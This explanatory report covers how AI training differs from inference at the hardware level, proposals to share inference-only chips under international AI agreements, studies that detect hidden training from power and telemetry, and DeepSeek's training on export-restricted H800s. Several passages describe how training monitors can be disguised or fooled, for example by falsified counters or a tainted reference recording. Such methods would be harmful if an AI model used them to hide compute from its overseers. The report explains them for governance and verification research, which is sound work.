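# Inference chips that cannot train AI models: how they work, what they cost, and whether sharing them could withhold training

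## Training, inference and the idea of sharing chips that do only one

A modern AI model consists mostly of weights, the numbers that determine what its neural network computes. Developers train a model by repeatedly running the network on examples, measuring how wrong its outputs are, and adjusting the weights to make them less wrong. Inference is running the finished model with its weights unchanged. Most chips in AI data centers can do both. Some newer chips are much better at inference than at training, and a few of them have one model's weights built permanently into the silicon.

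Inference-only chips matter to AI policy because a country might be able to share them with another country, giving it useful AI capacity without the means to build new models. Whether this can work depends on what training requires of a chip that inference does not.

### One token through a small model

Language models read and write text as tokens, which are words, pieces of words or single characters. *microgpt* (2026), by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, presents a 200-line program that both trains and runs a very small language model of the GPT type. The program learns from about 32,000 first names and then generates new ones. Its model has 27 tokens (the 26 letters and a marker for the edge of a name) and 4,192 weights, whereas large commercial models have hundreds of billions. The network is a transformer, the design behind almost all current language models.

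Suppose the program has produced "em" and needs a next letter. It looks up the short list of numbers that represents "m" in a table of weights, then adds a second list that represents the letter's position in the name. In the next step, called attention, the program multiplies the combined list by three grids of weights to get three new lists, the query, the key and the value. It compares the query of "m" with the key of each token so far, and the closer the match, the more of that token's value it adds to a mixture. This is how the earlier "e" affects the guess about what follows "m". The program then multiplies the result by another grid of weights, sets any negative numbers to zero, and multiplies by a second grid. A last grid turns the result into 27 scores, one for each possible next token, and a formula converts the scores into probabilities. The program draws a letter at random according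 to those probabilities, perhaps a second "m", and repeats the process from there.

Engineers call this computation, from input to output, the forward pass, and it does not change any of the weights. Larger models repeat the attention step and the step after it through dozens of layers, but they still perform one multiplication and one addition per weight for each token.

The keys and values of earlier tokens do not change either, so a model can store them instead of computing them again. *All About Transformer Inference*, a chapter of the online textbook *How To Scale Your Model*, describes this store, the KV cache, as the main thing that inference must keep in memory besides the weights.

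### What training adds

Training begins with the same forward pass, on text where the right answer is already known. In "emma", the letter after "em" is "m". If the model gives that letter a probability of 0.05, its loss (the measure of error, here the negative natural logarithm of the probability) is about 3.0. At a probability of 0.5, the loss is about 0.7.

Backpropagation then calculates how much each weight contributed to the loss, working backward through the layers from the error at the output. For example, one multiplication in the network might be y = w × x, where w is a weight and x is a number from the previous layer. If an error signal e arrives at y, the gradient for the weight is e × x, which is the rate at which the loss changes as w changes. The signal passed to the earlier layer is e × w. The backward pass therefore needs the weights again, and it also needs x, so the chip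 must keep the intermediate results of the forward pass until the error signal comes back.

An optimizer uses the gradients to change the weights. The simplest kind replaces each weight w with w − η × gradient, where η is a small number that sets the size of the step. Karpathy's program uses a common optimizer called Adam, which also keeps running averages of past gradients for every weight. These averages are called the optimizer state. Each round changes all 4,192 weights slightly, and the program then repeats the process with the next name. Training a large model repeats the same cycle over trillions of tokens and takes far more memory than inference.

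Most of this work is multiplication of the kind that inference already uses. Karpathy writes that his file contains the full algorithm, including training, and that "everything else is just efficiency". It would be hard to withhold training by withholding the method, because the method fits on a few pages. Hardware matters because it affects how efficiently the method runs.

### Where the weights sit, and why fetching them is slow

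A chip can hold weights in several kinds of memory. SRAM is fast, rewritable memory on the chip itself, but each bit takes up a lot of area, so chips have little of it. High-bandwidth memory (HBM) consists of stacks of DRAM, the standard working memory in computers, placed beside the processor. It is also rewritable, and it holds far more data than SRAM but is slower to read. Among NVIDIA's current products, the Groq 3 LPU, an inference chip, has 500 megabytes of SRAM, which NVIDIA says it can read at 150 terabytes per second. The Rubin GPU has 288 gigabytes of HBM, which it can read at 22 terabytes per second, according to the hardware site 3DTested. The Rubin's HBM therefore holds 576 times as much data as the LPU's SRAM, at about one-seventh the speed.

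Mask ROM differs from both because its contents are set when the chip is manufactured and cannot be rewritten. Flash memory, the kind in memory cards, falls in between because it can be rewritten, but writing wears it out. In *Challenges and Research Directions for Large Language Model Inference Hardware*, Ma and Patterson (2026) propose stacks of flash for holding weights during inference, when the weights don't change. Flash would be a bad match for training, which rewrites every weight at every step.

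Inference consists of two tasks, and memory speed matters so much because of the second. In the first, prefill, the model processes all the prompt's tokens at once. In the second, decode, it generates the answer one token at a time, since each new token depends on those before it. During prefill, a chip can fetch a weight from memory once and apply it to hundreds of tokens, but during decode for a single user, it has to fetch the weight again for each token.

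According to How To Scale Your Model, Google's TPU v5e, an AI accelerator, can perform 197 trillion operations per second and read 820 billion bytes per second from its HBM, or 240 operations for every byte. A 16-bit weight takes up two bytes and needs two operations per token, so decode for one user performs about one operation per byte and leaves more than 99% of the chip's arithmetic capacity unused. A prompt of more than 240 tokens, however, keeps the arithmetic units busy. The textbook's chapter on serving models calculates that if the chip's 16 gigabytes of memory are full, reading them once takes 19 milliseconds, so no user can get more than about fifty tokens per second, however fast the arithmetic is.

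Operators partly avoid this by batching, which means fetching the weights once for many users. *SPAD* (2025), a proposal for separate prefill and decode chips, found in its modeling that decode can become limited by arithmetic when batches are large enough. But each user needs a separate KV cache. For the 13-billion-weight version of Meta's Llama 2, *How To Scale Your Model* puts the cache for one text of 8,192 tokens at 6.7 gigabytes, compared with 26 gigabytes for the weights, and a group of eight TPUs runs out of memory at around sixteen such users. Bigger batches also don't help with attention, which *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* (2026) describes as limited by memory bandwidth at any batch size. The usual claim that memory is the bottleneck in text generation therefore holds well for interactive use but less well for bulk processing.

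The split between prefill and decode matters for policy because a chip built for only one of them may be less useful for training. Ma and Patterson point out that prefill resembles training, since both process many tokens in parallel, while decode is quite different. A chip that processes long prompts quickly therefore keeps much of the arithmetic capacity that training needs. A chip built only for decode can omit most of it, and *The Economics of AI Decoding Chips* (2026) argues for rebalancing hardware in roughly this direction to reduce cost. Fetching weights takes energy as well as time, and Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Hardwired-Neurons Language Processing Units as General-Purpose Cognitive Substrates*, attribute most of the power draw of current systems to it. Companies build weights into the chip to avoid this and make inference cheap and fast, and any obstacle to training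 is a side effect.

### The sharing idea

Under the proposal, states that agree to limit AI development, for example by giving up large training runs, would receive in exchange chips that can run good models but cannot train new ones. The recipients would get the practical benefits of AI, and the suppliers would not increase the number of places where someone could build a dangerous system.

Both halves of the exchange appear in work from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that considers the development of superintelligent AI under present conditions likely to kill everyone. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025), Scher and Thiergart name benefit sharing as one possible part of an agreement. Separately, they hope for future chips that "can execute AI inference but are highly inefficient for AI training". They value such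 chips more for inspection than for sharing, because inspectors would have less to watch if they could rule out some hardware as incapable of a large training run. States could also accept limits that go further than a cap on training runs, up to the postponement of superintelligence set out in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025).

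Ordinary GPUs (graphics processing units, the standard processors for AI) do not suit the exchange because they can also train models. NVIDIA describes its Rubin GPU system as a general-purpose workhorse "for training and inference". Ma and Patterson note that the inference versions of GPUs and TPUs have historically been scaled-down training systems, with fewer chips or less memory. Such systems can still train models. AI Frontiers' *Exporting Advanced Chips Is Good for Nvidia, Not the US* points out that American companies have no control over what customers do with exported chips after the sale. Even if a government sincerely promised to use its GPUs only for inference, nothing in the hardware would stop it from later using them for training.

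MIRI's *Summary* of the Scher and Thiergart report calls for chips "designed solely for inference rather than merely specialized for it". It is less clear what such a design would look like. Ansari (2026) argues in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* that the hardware mechanisms in policy proposals have received little engineering analysis. This criticism applies here, since "inference chip" covers products that have little in common.

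### Three grades of chip

An inference-specialized chip is programmable, but its designers have balanced its memory and arithmetic mainly for inference. The Groq 3 LPU is one example. Its compiler, the software that translates a model into instructions for the chip, plans every calculation and every movement of data in advance. StorageReview's *NVIDIA Groq 3 LPX Enters Full Production* reports that NVIDIA has released a rack-sized system built from 256 of these chips. More Than Moore's *NVIDIA Introduces Groq LP30 and LPX Nodes* recounts that the startup Groq originally built its hardware for convolutional networks, an older type used mostly on images, and later adapted it to transformers. That history makes it doubtful that such hardware could be limited permanently to one task. NVIDIA also offers the system as a companion to Rubin GPUs, which handle prefill and attention, so a country that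 received the full package would also get GPUs that can train models.

A fixed-architecture chip runs one family of network structures but accepts new weights. Liu and colleagues give the example of Sohu, a chip from the startup Etched that has the transformer's flow of data built into its circuits. The owner of such a chip could load a newer transformer but could not run a network with a different structure.

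A hardwired chip has one model's weights built permanently into its circuits. The HC1, from the startup Taalas, contains Llama 3.1 8B, a small model that Meta released in 2024, and heise online's *AI inference cast in silicon* confirms that it can run no other model. The trade magazine Electronics For You describes the storage as based on mask ROM. Bajic writes in the company's announcement, *The path to ubiquitous AI*, that the chip still supports LoRA adapters, small sets of additional weights that change a model's behavior while the original weights stay fixed. According to The Kaitchup's *Taalas HC1*, the chip has some SRAM for these adapters and the KV cache.

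### Three meanings of "cannot train"

A chip described as unable to train AI models may only be unable to train them efficiently. Whether that inefficiency would prevent training depends on who is trying. A state might train on a chip that made the job five times as expensive, even though a company would not. Scher and Thiergart warn against mistaking what companies do to save money for the limit of what states could do. They assume governments willing to spend billions of dollars, and they want safeguards that make a forbidden training run take more than 100 times as long. A tenfold handicap falls well short of that, and a state could make up for much of it by using more chips, if it could get and connect them. Scher and Thiergart judge that current inference-specialized chips "are not all sufficiently limited".

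The claim may instead mean that a chip cannot train with today's software. The maker supplies a compiler that handles the forward pass, and nobody has written the rest, so the obstacle is programmers' time. The training algorithm is public and short, and Karpathy wrote it in 200 lines. Getting it to run tolerably on a chip with half a gigabyte of memory and a rigid schedule would still be a serious engineering project, and it might fail. MIRI says Sohu and Groq's chips would probably be inefficient at pre-training, the first and largest stage of training, "if they work at all", but that a determined state might be able to use them anyway. This is a guess, and MIRI cites no test of either chip.

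In the strongest sense, a chip "cannot train" if it has no physical means of changing its weights. Mask ROM meets this definition because its contents cannot be changed after manufacture, even with better software or a larger budget. This applies only to the weights in the ROM, however. The HC1 also has adapters in rewritable memory next to the ROM, and a training procedure could adjust those.

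## What training requires of a chip that inference does not

Most of a neural network's arithmetic takes place in linear layers. A linear layer multiplies a list of numbers x by a grid of weights W to produce a new list, y = Wx. To get each number in y, the chip multiplies the entries in one row of W by the matching entries of x and adds up the products. Inference is mostly this operation, repeated with a different grid for each layer. Training also requires this operation, plus three others that use the same grid.

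### The matrix operations of one layer

In a tiny example layer, W has the rows (2, 1) and (0, 3), and x is (1, 2). The forward pass gives y = (4, 6). Backpropagation then delivers an error signal at the output, say e = (0.5, −1), which means the loss would fall if the first output were smaller and the second larger.

The layer has to pass an error signal, Wᵀe, to the layer before it. Wᵀ, the transpose of W, is the same grid with its rows and columns swapped. In the example, the signal is (1, −2.5). The chip can compute it with its ordinary multipliers and adders, but has to read the weights down the columns instead of along the rows. Google's TPUs have units that transpose matrices, next to the large arrays of multipliers that do most of the computation (Jouppi, Lakshmanamurthy and colleagues, 2026, *Google's Training Supercomputers from TPU v2 to Ironwood*). A chip without such units could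 store a second, transposed copy of W, but this would double the memory that the weights take up.

The gradient for the weights is the outer product e xᵀ, which multiplies every entry of e by every entry of x. The result has the same shape as W, here with the rows (0.5, 1) and (−1, −2). To compute it, the chip needs the stored input x and enough memory for a result as large as the weights. Training processes thousands of tokens at a time and adds up their outer products, so the whole step becomes one large matrix multiplication, which arithmetic units built for long prompts handle well.

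Finally, the chip writes new weights. With a step size of 0.1, the rows of W become (1.95, 0.9) and (0.1, 3.2). The same input now gives y = (3.75, 6.5), so both outputs have moved in the right direction. This step takes little arithmetic, but the memory has to be rewritable.

The transposed product and the outer product each take one multiplication and one addition per weight for every token, as the forward pass does, so the backward pass takes about twice as much arithmetic as the forward pass. *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (Rahman and Tajdari, 2026) treats this ratio as a physical constraint on anyone who tries to disguise training. Training on a token therefore takes about three times as much arithmetic as processing it in inference, which would not stop a state from training models.

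If the chip accepts new weights, it doesn't strictly need special circuits for the backward pass either. An operator could load Wᵀ as though it were the weights of another layer and feed in e. To get the outer product, the operator could load the stored inputs as though they were weights. The forward-pass circuits could then do both calculations, though all this reloading would be slow. Neither method works on a hardwired chip, because nobody can load anything into its grid. But an operator who could feed inputs to a single layer and read its outputs could still learn the layer's weights and use them to calculate Wᵀe. For a layer with 4,096 inputs, this would take only 4,096 forward passes.

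Google's experience also suggests that few hardware features are useful only for training. Jouppi and colleagues list six features that they think define a successful training chip: large arrays of multipliers, narrow number formats with a wide range, HBM, fast links between chips, on-chip memory controlled by software, and units for arithmetic other than matrix multiplication. All six are also useful for inference.

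### Memory for 8 billion weights

Llama 3.1 8B, the model in Taalas's HC1, has about 8 billion weights. Developers usually train in mixed precision, where the chip multiplies 16-bit numbers but keeps more precise copies of the values it updates. With the Adam optimizer, each weight needs 16 bytes of memory: 2 for the 16-bit weight, 2 for its gradient, 4 for a 32-bit master copy, and 4 for each of the two running averages that Adam keeps. For 8 billion weights, that is 128 gigabytes, not counting activations (the intermediate results of the forward pass). Inference with 4-bit weights needs 4 gigabytes plus the KV cache.

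The training state of this small model would fill all 128 gigabytes of SRAM in a full rack of 256 Groq 3 LPUs. A single Rubin GPU could hold the same state with 160 gigabytes of memory left over.

Standard training takes 32 times as much memory per weight as storing a model with 4-bit weights, which limits the size of the model someone can train but doesn't prevent training. Hardware that can serve a model with a trillion 4-bit weights must have at least 500 gigabytes of memory, which is enough for the standard training state of a model with 31 billion weights. Sharing hardware that can serve larger models, including mixture-of-experts models (which keep many alternative blocks of weights and use only a few for each token), also gives the recipient more memory for training.

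Long contexts narrow the gap further. For each token, Llama 3.1 8B stores 2,048 key and value numbers in each of its 32 layers, or 131 kilobytes in total at 16 bits per number. A text of 8,192 tokens needs 1.1 gigabytes of KV cache, and one of 131,072 tokens needs 17 gigabytes. Eight texts of the longer length, one per user, would need 137 gigabytes, more than the training state above.

Developers can also make the training state smaller. Storing Adam's running averages in 8 bits instead of 32 saves 6 bytes per weight. Dropping the master copy saves another 4 bytes, but small updates can then be lost to rounding. BF16, the 16-bit format that Google introduced, has only 7 bits for the fraction, so the next number it can represent after 1 is about 1.008. Ordinary rounding would discard an update from 1 to 1.001, and this can happen at every step. One remedy is to round up or down at random,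 with probabilities that make the result correct on average. The chip can also apply each layer's gradient as soon as the gradient is computed, so it never holds all the gradients at once.

| Method, for 8 billion weights | Bytes per weight | Total before activations or KV cache |
|---|---|---|
| Mixed precision with Adam | 16 | 128 GB |
| The same, with 8-bit running averages | 10 | 80 GB |
| Also without a 32-bit master copy | 6 | 48 GB |
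| Also applying gradients layer by layer | about 4 | about 32 GB |
| Adapter training on fixed 4-bit weights | about 0.6 | about 4.7 GB |
| Inference with 4-bit weights | 0.5 | 4 GB |

Training also needs memory for activations. By a rough count, the simplest way of training Llama 3.1 8B keeps about 70,000 numbers per token in each layer, 34 times as many as the KV cache holds. For a single text of 8,192 tokens, that is about 36 gigabytes. To save memory, the chip can store just the input to each layer, about 2 gigabytes in all, and recompute the rest of a layer when the error signal reaches it. This adds one forward pass, which raises the total arithmetic by about a third.

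Training only an adapter takes nearly as little memory as inference. A typical LoRA adapter for this model might have 42 million weights, which take up 0.7 gigabytes at 16 bytes each, while the 8 billion original weights stay fixed at 4 bits each. The chip computes no outer products for the fixed weights and never writes to them. It still needs to compute Wᵀe, because the error signal has to travel back through the fixed layers to reach the adapters in earlier ones. (Methods that learn from forward passes alone try to avoid this step too.) Limited memory is therefore a poor barrier to modifying a model that someone else has trained. It is a somewhat better barrier to training a new one, since an adapter has too few weights to replace the original training.

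### Number formats and rewritable memory

Inference tolerates coarse numbers better than training does. Gradients vary enormously in size, and a format with evenly spaced values, such as an 8-bit integer, rounds the small ones to zero unless software rescales them carefully. Jouppi and colleagues explain that Google chose BF16 because range matters more than precision in neural networks. Google's chips multiply in BF16 and add the products in 32 bits.

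A chip that supports several number formats slows down only modestly when it switches to a more precise one. *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) gives the peak rates of NVIDIA's A100, a GPU from 2020, as 624 trillion operations per second for 8-bit integers and 312 trillion for 16-bit floating-point numbers, so switching from the first to the second halves the speed. A chip with only 4-bit integer multipliers would slow down more. Software could still build a 16-bit multiplication out of sixteen 4-bit ones, but it would need extra steps to add the pieces and keep track of the scale. The work would be well over ten times slower, but still possible.

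Low-precision training is narrowing the difference between the number formats that training and inference need. Ironwood, Google's 2025 chip, runs 8-bit floating-point arithmetic at twice its BF16 rate, and Google includes 8-bit and 4-bit floating point among the formats that suit training chips. If developers train in the same formats they use for inference, a supplier can't withhold training by removing those formats without also removing them for inference.

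The need to rewrite weights separates training from inference more sharply than any other feature, but it is an obstacle only with some kinds of memory. An ordinary inference chip must load a model, so it already keeps the weights in memory that it can rewrite. Flash would make training harder because it wears out and because, as Ma and Patterson note, it reads data in blocks of several kilobytes with a delay of microseconds. A training run of 15 trillion tokens in batches of 15 million would rewrite every weight a million times, whereas flash cells typically last for between a thousand and a hundred thousand rewrites. An operator could keep the weights in other memory during training, if the system had enough of it. The system will always have some, because the KV cache changes with every token and flash can't hold that either.

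### Links between chips

When many chips train a model together, each group of chips usually works on different examples and computes its own gradients. The groups must then combine their gradients before the next update. For a model with 8 billion weights, one set of 16-bit gradients is 16 gigabytes. Inference does not need this exchange, because one user's answer does not depend on another's.

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* proposes using this difference. Scher and Thiergart give the example of 128 chips with fast links to one another but a very slow link to the outside, which is fast enough for tokens but too slow for gradients. If the group produced 100,000 tokens per second and sent each as a 4-byte number, it would need 400 kilobytes per second. At that speed, sending one set of gradients for the 8-billion-weight model would take about eleven hours,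 and a large training run needs many thousands of exchanges.

That wide margin depends on the wiring around the chips rather than the chips themselves. The arrangement doesn't prevent the 128 chips from training a smaller model among themselves. Scher and Thiergart also warn that the limit could be defeated by advances in distributed training that let groups of chips exchange data less often or in smaller amounts. The best-known case of a developer working around this kind of restriction is DeepSeek's training on H800 GPUs, whose links NVIDIA had slowed to comply with export rules.

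Within a group of linked chips, training and inference are becoming more alike. Before large language models, Ma and Patterson write, inference usually ran on one chip while training needed a supercomputer. Today's models are too big for one chip, and mixture-of-experts designs spread them across even more chips by dividing weights into blocks called experts, of which DeepSeek-V3 has 256. Inference still sends smaller messages than training and depends more on low delay than on high bandwidth, so a designer could save money with lower-bandwidth links. But a system that can serve the largest models needs good links between many chips, and a supplier who cut their bandwidth enough to prevent training within the group would probably make the system bad at inference too.

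### Software

The maker of an inference chip may supply no software for the backward pass, but frameworks such as Google's JAX derive the backward pass automatically from the forward pass, so developers rarely write it by hand. They must then get the chip's compiler to accept the derived backward pass. This is routine engineering on a chip with general matrix instructions, but it is much harder on a chip with a rigid schedule, such as the Groq 3 LPU, especially without the maker's documentation. Even so, software is the least durable of these barriers, because once one team has it working, it could be copied to every chip of that type.

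### Telling the workloads apart by measurement

If a shared chip can train models, its supplier will want to know whether it is being used to do so. In 2026, several groups tested whether power draw and similar signals reveal this. Almost all the measurements come from NVIDIA GPUs, so they show how training and inference differ on hardware that can do both.

Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, clamped a current probe around the power cables of one H200 GPU. They made 930 five-second recordings of seventeen language models and 25 other workloads, and fitted a classifier that first separates AI from other computing and then training from inference. It was right 97% of the time on models it had not been fitted on. The clearest sign of training was a brief dip in current during the optimizer update, when the chip rewrites the model's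 weights. The current dips because the update moves a lot of data but does little arithmetic. The inference recordings covered only prompt processing, which probably made the test harder because prompt processing resembles training. They did not include decoding, the more common kind of inference.

They then tried four ways of disguising the training, which cut its speed by 28% to 69%. When trained on examples of the other three methods, the classifier caught three of the four at least 99% of the time. The exception mixed small LoRA updates into ordinary inference, which lowered detection to between 48% and 88%, depending on the model. Adding a rule that checks for the dip in current brought detection back to 98% or more. The LoRA method rewrites very few weights, which brings its memory needs closest to those of inference and also makes it the hardest to detect.

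Rahman and Tajdari instead used the GPU's built-in counters, which report measurements such as power, temperature and memory use once a second. They ran 1,404 jobs on nine GPU models. Their classifier reached 98.2% accuracy, with false alarms on 3.06% of non-training jobs. In April, Ansari had noted that nobody had published a false-alarm rate for detecting training from power draw. A 3.06% rate is high for large-scale use, since a country that ran 10,000 non-training jobs would set off about 300 false alarms. To test disguises, the team left one of 20 families of disguise out of the classifier's examples at a time. Average accuracy on the missing family was 92%, but accuracy on the hardest disguises ranged from 43% to 87%.

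The operator of a shared chip controls the software that reads the counters and could falsify the readings unless the chip protects them. In *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance*, Monfared, Ganji and colleagues (2026) look for timing and memory signals that would remain usable in that case. The classifier also transfers unevenly between chips. It was more than 90% accurate when moved from one data-center GPU to another, but often less than 50% accurate when moved from a consumer GPU to a data-center GPU. A new inference chip, with a different balance of memory and arithmetic, would presumably need its own measurements.

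*Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (Kimpson, 2026) avoided both problems by recording only the permitted work on the monitored GPU and flagging anything that looked different. The method flagged at least 99.9% of five-second windows that contained training, including disguised training, and raised false alarms on 0.6% of decode windows and 0.1% of idle ones. When run continuously, it caught all 188 episodes in which training alternated with inference, typically within three seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours. One alarm is too few to estimate a rate reliably, but at that rate 10,000 GPUs would produce about 27,000 false alarms a day. The experiment used one GPU and a model with 168 million weights, far smaller than the models that states would care about. The method also depends on an honest reference recording. When Kimpson added 18 windows of training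 to the 340 windows that set the alarm threshold, the monitor missed every instance of one kind of hidden training and gave no sign of a fault.

An inspector who can measure only a whole building's power supply can look for the regular rhythm of training. During training, many chips compute together and then pause to exchange gradients, about once a second, while inference requests arrive irregularly. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) used a method from sonar to track this rhythm as it drifted, working entirely with simulated power data. The method detected at least 96% of undisguised training runs at a false-alarm rate of 1%. Extreme variation in the amount of work per step hid up to 73% of five-minute observations, but at least 87% of runs disguised this way were still detected within a day. In small-scale tests, the disguise raised the compute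 needed for the same result by 93% to 267%. Other machinery with a one-second cycle could also trigger the alarm.

Total energy use is much less informative than the pattern over time. In their A100 study, the same three researchers calculated how much computation an operator could hide from a perfect power meter. The worst case was 1.16 times the machine's full declared capacity, which is possible because hidden work may use a faster number format than the declared work. A schedule they ran on the GPUs hid 0.41 of capacity. The worst case fell to 0.059 only when they assumed, among other restrictions, that an inspector could rerun the declared work under known conditions.

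The case for using network traffic as a signal still depends on the argument about gradients and tokens. Traffic is probably the most promising signal for large runs, because it differs so much between training and inference, and the least useful for a small run that stays within one group of chips.

The table sorts the hardware differences by whether an operator with enough money could overcome them.

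| Feature | What training adds | What blurs the difference | Physical limit or added cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Write access to weights | A new value for every weight at every step | Adapters in rewritable memory beside fixed weights | Physical limit in mask ROM; wear and delay in flash; no obstacle in SRAM or HBM |
| Transposed product | Reading the weights by column | A second copy of the weights, or reloading | Added cost if the chip accepts new weights; close to a physical limit in one-way fixed wiring |
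| Outer product | A large matrix multiplication for each layer | Arithmetic units built for long prompts | Added cost |
| Memory capacity | 16 bytes per weight, against 0.5 for 4-bit inference | Smaller optimizer states, larger models, long contexts | Added cost |
| Stored activations | About 36 GB for one text of 8,192 tokens | Recomputation | Added cost, about a third more arithmetic |
| Number formats | Wide range and more exact sums | Training in 8 or 4 bits | Added cost |
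| Links between chips | Exchange of gradients | Models served across many chips; less frequent exchanges | Added cost, mostly in time |
| Software | Backward pass and optimizer | Automatic derivation of the backward pass | Added cost, in programmers' time |

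## GPUs with restricted interconnect, and DeepSeek's training on them

The best-documented attempt to hinder AI training by limiting one hardware feature is the US export rule of October 2022. It restricted sales to China of powerful chips that could also exchange data quickly with other chips. NVIDIA responded with a GPU that had slower links, and the Chinese company DeepSeek used 2,048 of these GPUs to train DeepSeek-V3, which was the strongest open model of its time according to DeepSeek's own tests. The restriction was mild compared with those in current proposals, though people often cite DeepSeek's success as proof that restricting links between chips doesn't work.

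### The export thresholds

The US Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022) required a license to export a chip to China only if the chip met two conditions. The chip had to exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes per second or more, counting both directions and excluding transfers to and from working memory. It also had to score at least 4,800 for arithmetic, calculated by multiplying its trillions of operations per second by the number of bits in each operation. NVIDIA's A100 narrowly met both conditions, with links that run at exactly 600 gigabytes per second and a score of 4,992 from 312 trillion 16-bit operations per second.

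A chip with slower links could therefore do arithmetic at any speed. NVIDIA's H800 was a version of its H100 for this market. *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* (Zhao, Deng and colleagues, 2025), a paper by DeepSeek's engineers on the project's hardware lessons, reports that NVIDIA cut the bandwidth of NVLink, its link between GPUs, from 900 to 400 gigabytes per second. NVIDIA also reduced the chip's 64-bit arithmetic, which matters for scientific simulation but hardly at all for AI. The paper's figures imply a peak of about 988 trillion 16-bit operations per second, which gives a score of about 15,800, more than three times the threshold.

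A year later, the Bureau of Industry and Security dropped the bandwidth condition. Its *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) explains that some uncontrolled chips offered "nearly comparable AI model training capability". In one reply to public comments, the Bureau says it is keeping the condition, but the new control text does not contain it. The new test uses the arithmetic score and performance density, which is the score per square millimeter of chip. The Bureau added density so that buyers could not get around the rule with a larger number of small chips. A score of 4,800 is enough on its own to put a chip under control. A second tier, which Export Compliance Daily describes, starts at a score of 2,400 for chips with a density of at least 1.6, or at 1,600 for chips with a density of at least 3.2. The Bureau was concerned that a buyer with enough resources could still train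 large systems on chips in this tier.

The H800 now needed a license, though Chinese companies had already stockpiled it, according to *Ban the H20*, a guest post by Somala on the newsletter ChinaTalk. NVIDIA designed its next chip for China, the H20, around the new test. The H20's score is about 2,370 and its density about 2.9, just below the limits of the second tier. NVIDIA cut the chip's arithmetic speed to less than a sixth of the H100's but restored the fast links and added memory.

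| | H100 | H800 | H20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16-bit operations per second | 988 trillion | 988 trillion | 148 trillion |
| Arithmetic score | 15,800 | 15,800 | 2,370 |
| Memory | 80 GB at 3.4 TB/s | 80 GB at 3.4 TB/s | 96 GB at 4.0 TB/s |
| NVLink, both directions | 900 GB/s | 400 GB/s | 900 GB/s |
| Operations per byte read from memory | 290 | 290 | 37 |

This balance suits decode, which needs few operations per byte. Somala reports that at small batch sizes the H20 generates up to 20% more tokens per second than the H100. The H20 can also train models, but slowly, and it would take about 13,700 of them to match the arithmetic speed of DeepSeek's 2,048 H800s. Somala cites an estimate by the research firm SemiAnalysis that NVIDIA made more than a million H20s in 2024, so getting enough of them would probably not be a serious obstacle. Somala argues for banning the H20 because inference capacity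 is itself valuable to a rival.

The US government began requiring licenses for the H20 in April 2025 and said that summer that it would grant them. In January 2026, the Bureau replaced its presumption of denial with case-by-case review for chips that have a score below 21,000 and memory bandwidth below 6.5 terabytes per second. The H100 and its successor, the H200, fall below both limits. The test now includes memory bandwidth, the feature that matters most for decode.

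### How DeepSeek adapted

DeepSeek-V3 is a mixture-of-experts model with 671 billion weights, of which it uses 37 billion for each token. In most layers, a router picks 8 of 256 experts for each token, and one further expert processes every token. During training, DeepSeek spread the 256 experts of each such layer over 64 GPUs in eight servers, or nodes. Data therefore had to move between GPUs twice in each of these layers, once to send tokens to their experts and once to return the results.

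The tokens travelled over NVLink within a node and over InfiniBand, a fast data-center network, between nodes. The H800's NVLink carries 400 gigabytes per second in total, or 200 in each direction, and DeepSeek got about 160 of those 200 in practice. InfiniBand carried 50 gigabytes per second per GPU. Zhao and colleagues write that each node had eight InfiniBand cards to make up for the H800's slower NVLink.

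DeepSeek also avoided tensor parallelism, the training method that depends most on NVLink. Tensor parallelism splits each grid of weights across several GPUs, which must then combine their partial results in every layer. DeepSeek instead assigned successive layers to sixteen groups of GPUs, with each group passing its results to the next. This needs much less communication, but each GPU has to hold whole grids of weights. To make room, the engineers stored Adam's running averages in 16 bits and recomputed some intermediate results during the backward pass.

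**Overlapping communication with computation.** According to the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), sending tokens between nodes took about as long as the computation. A GPU that does both at once needs only the longer of the two times, rather than their sum. Since the two times were about equal, perfect overlap would halve the total.

An expert can't start on a token before it arrives. DeepSeek's scheduling method, DualPipe, keeps the GPU busy in the meantime by pairing the forward pass of one small batch with the backward pass of another. It divides each pass into attention, sending tokens to the experts, the experts' computation, and sending the results back. While one batch's data is in transit, the GPU computes on the other batch. DualPipe also separates the two calculations of the backward pass, the error signal Wᵀe and the outer product e xᵀ. The earlier layer needs only the error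 signal, so the GPU can leave the outer product until it would otherwise be idle. The method requires two copies of the weights that each group of GPUs holds. DeepSeek had room for the second copy because it had spread the experts over so many GPUs.

**Limiting the nodes per token.** If a token's eight experts were on eight different nodes, the GPU would have to send the token over InfiniBand eight times. DeepSeek changed the router so that it first picks the four nodes whose experts best match the token, then chooses experts only from those nodes. The GPU sends the token over InfiniBand once to each node, at most four times in total, and NVLink carries copies to the right GPUs there. NVLink is 3.2 times as fast as InfiniBand on this hardware, so it can deliver a token to an average of 3.2 experts per node in the time InfiniBand takes to bring in the next token. DeepSeek calculated that the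 model could have used up to 13 experts per token in the same communication time. The restriction changed the model as well as the software, because the router can no longer always pick the best eight experts overall.

**Reserving processors for communication.** An H800 contains 132 small processors called streaming multiprocessors. DeepSeek assigned 20 of them, or 15%, to moving data. These 20 send tokens over InfiniBand, forward arriving tokens over NVLink, and add up the experts' results on the way back. The engineers wrote some of this code in PTX, NVIDIA's low-level instruction language, to keep it from slowing down the other 112 processors. They consider this wasteful and ask chip makers for a separate communication processor.

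**Training in 8 bits.** DeepSeek ran the forward pass and both calculations of the backward pass mostly in 8-bit floating point. Compared with 16-bit, this in theory doubles the speed of the arithmetic, and it halves the data sent to the experts. Because the format has a narrow range, one unusually large number can make a whole grid less accurate if all its numbers share a scale. DeepSeek limited this loss of accuracy to small groups by using a separate scale for every 128 activations and for every block of 128 by 128 weights.

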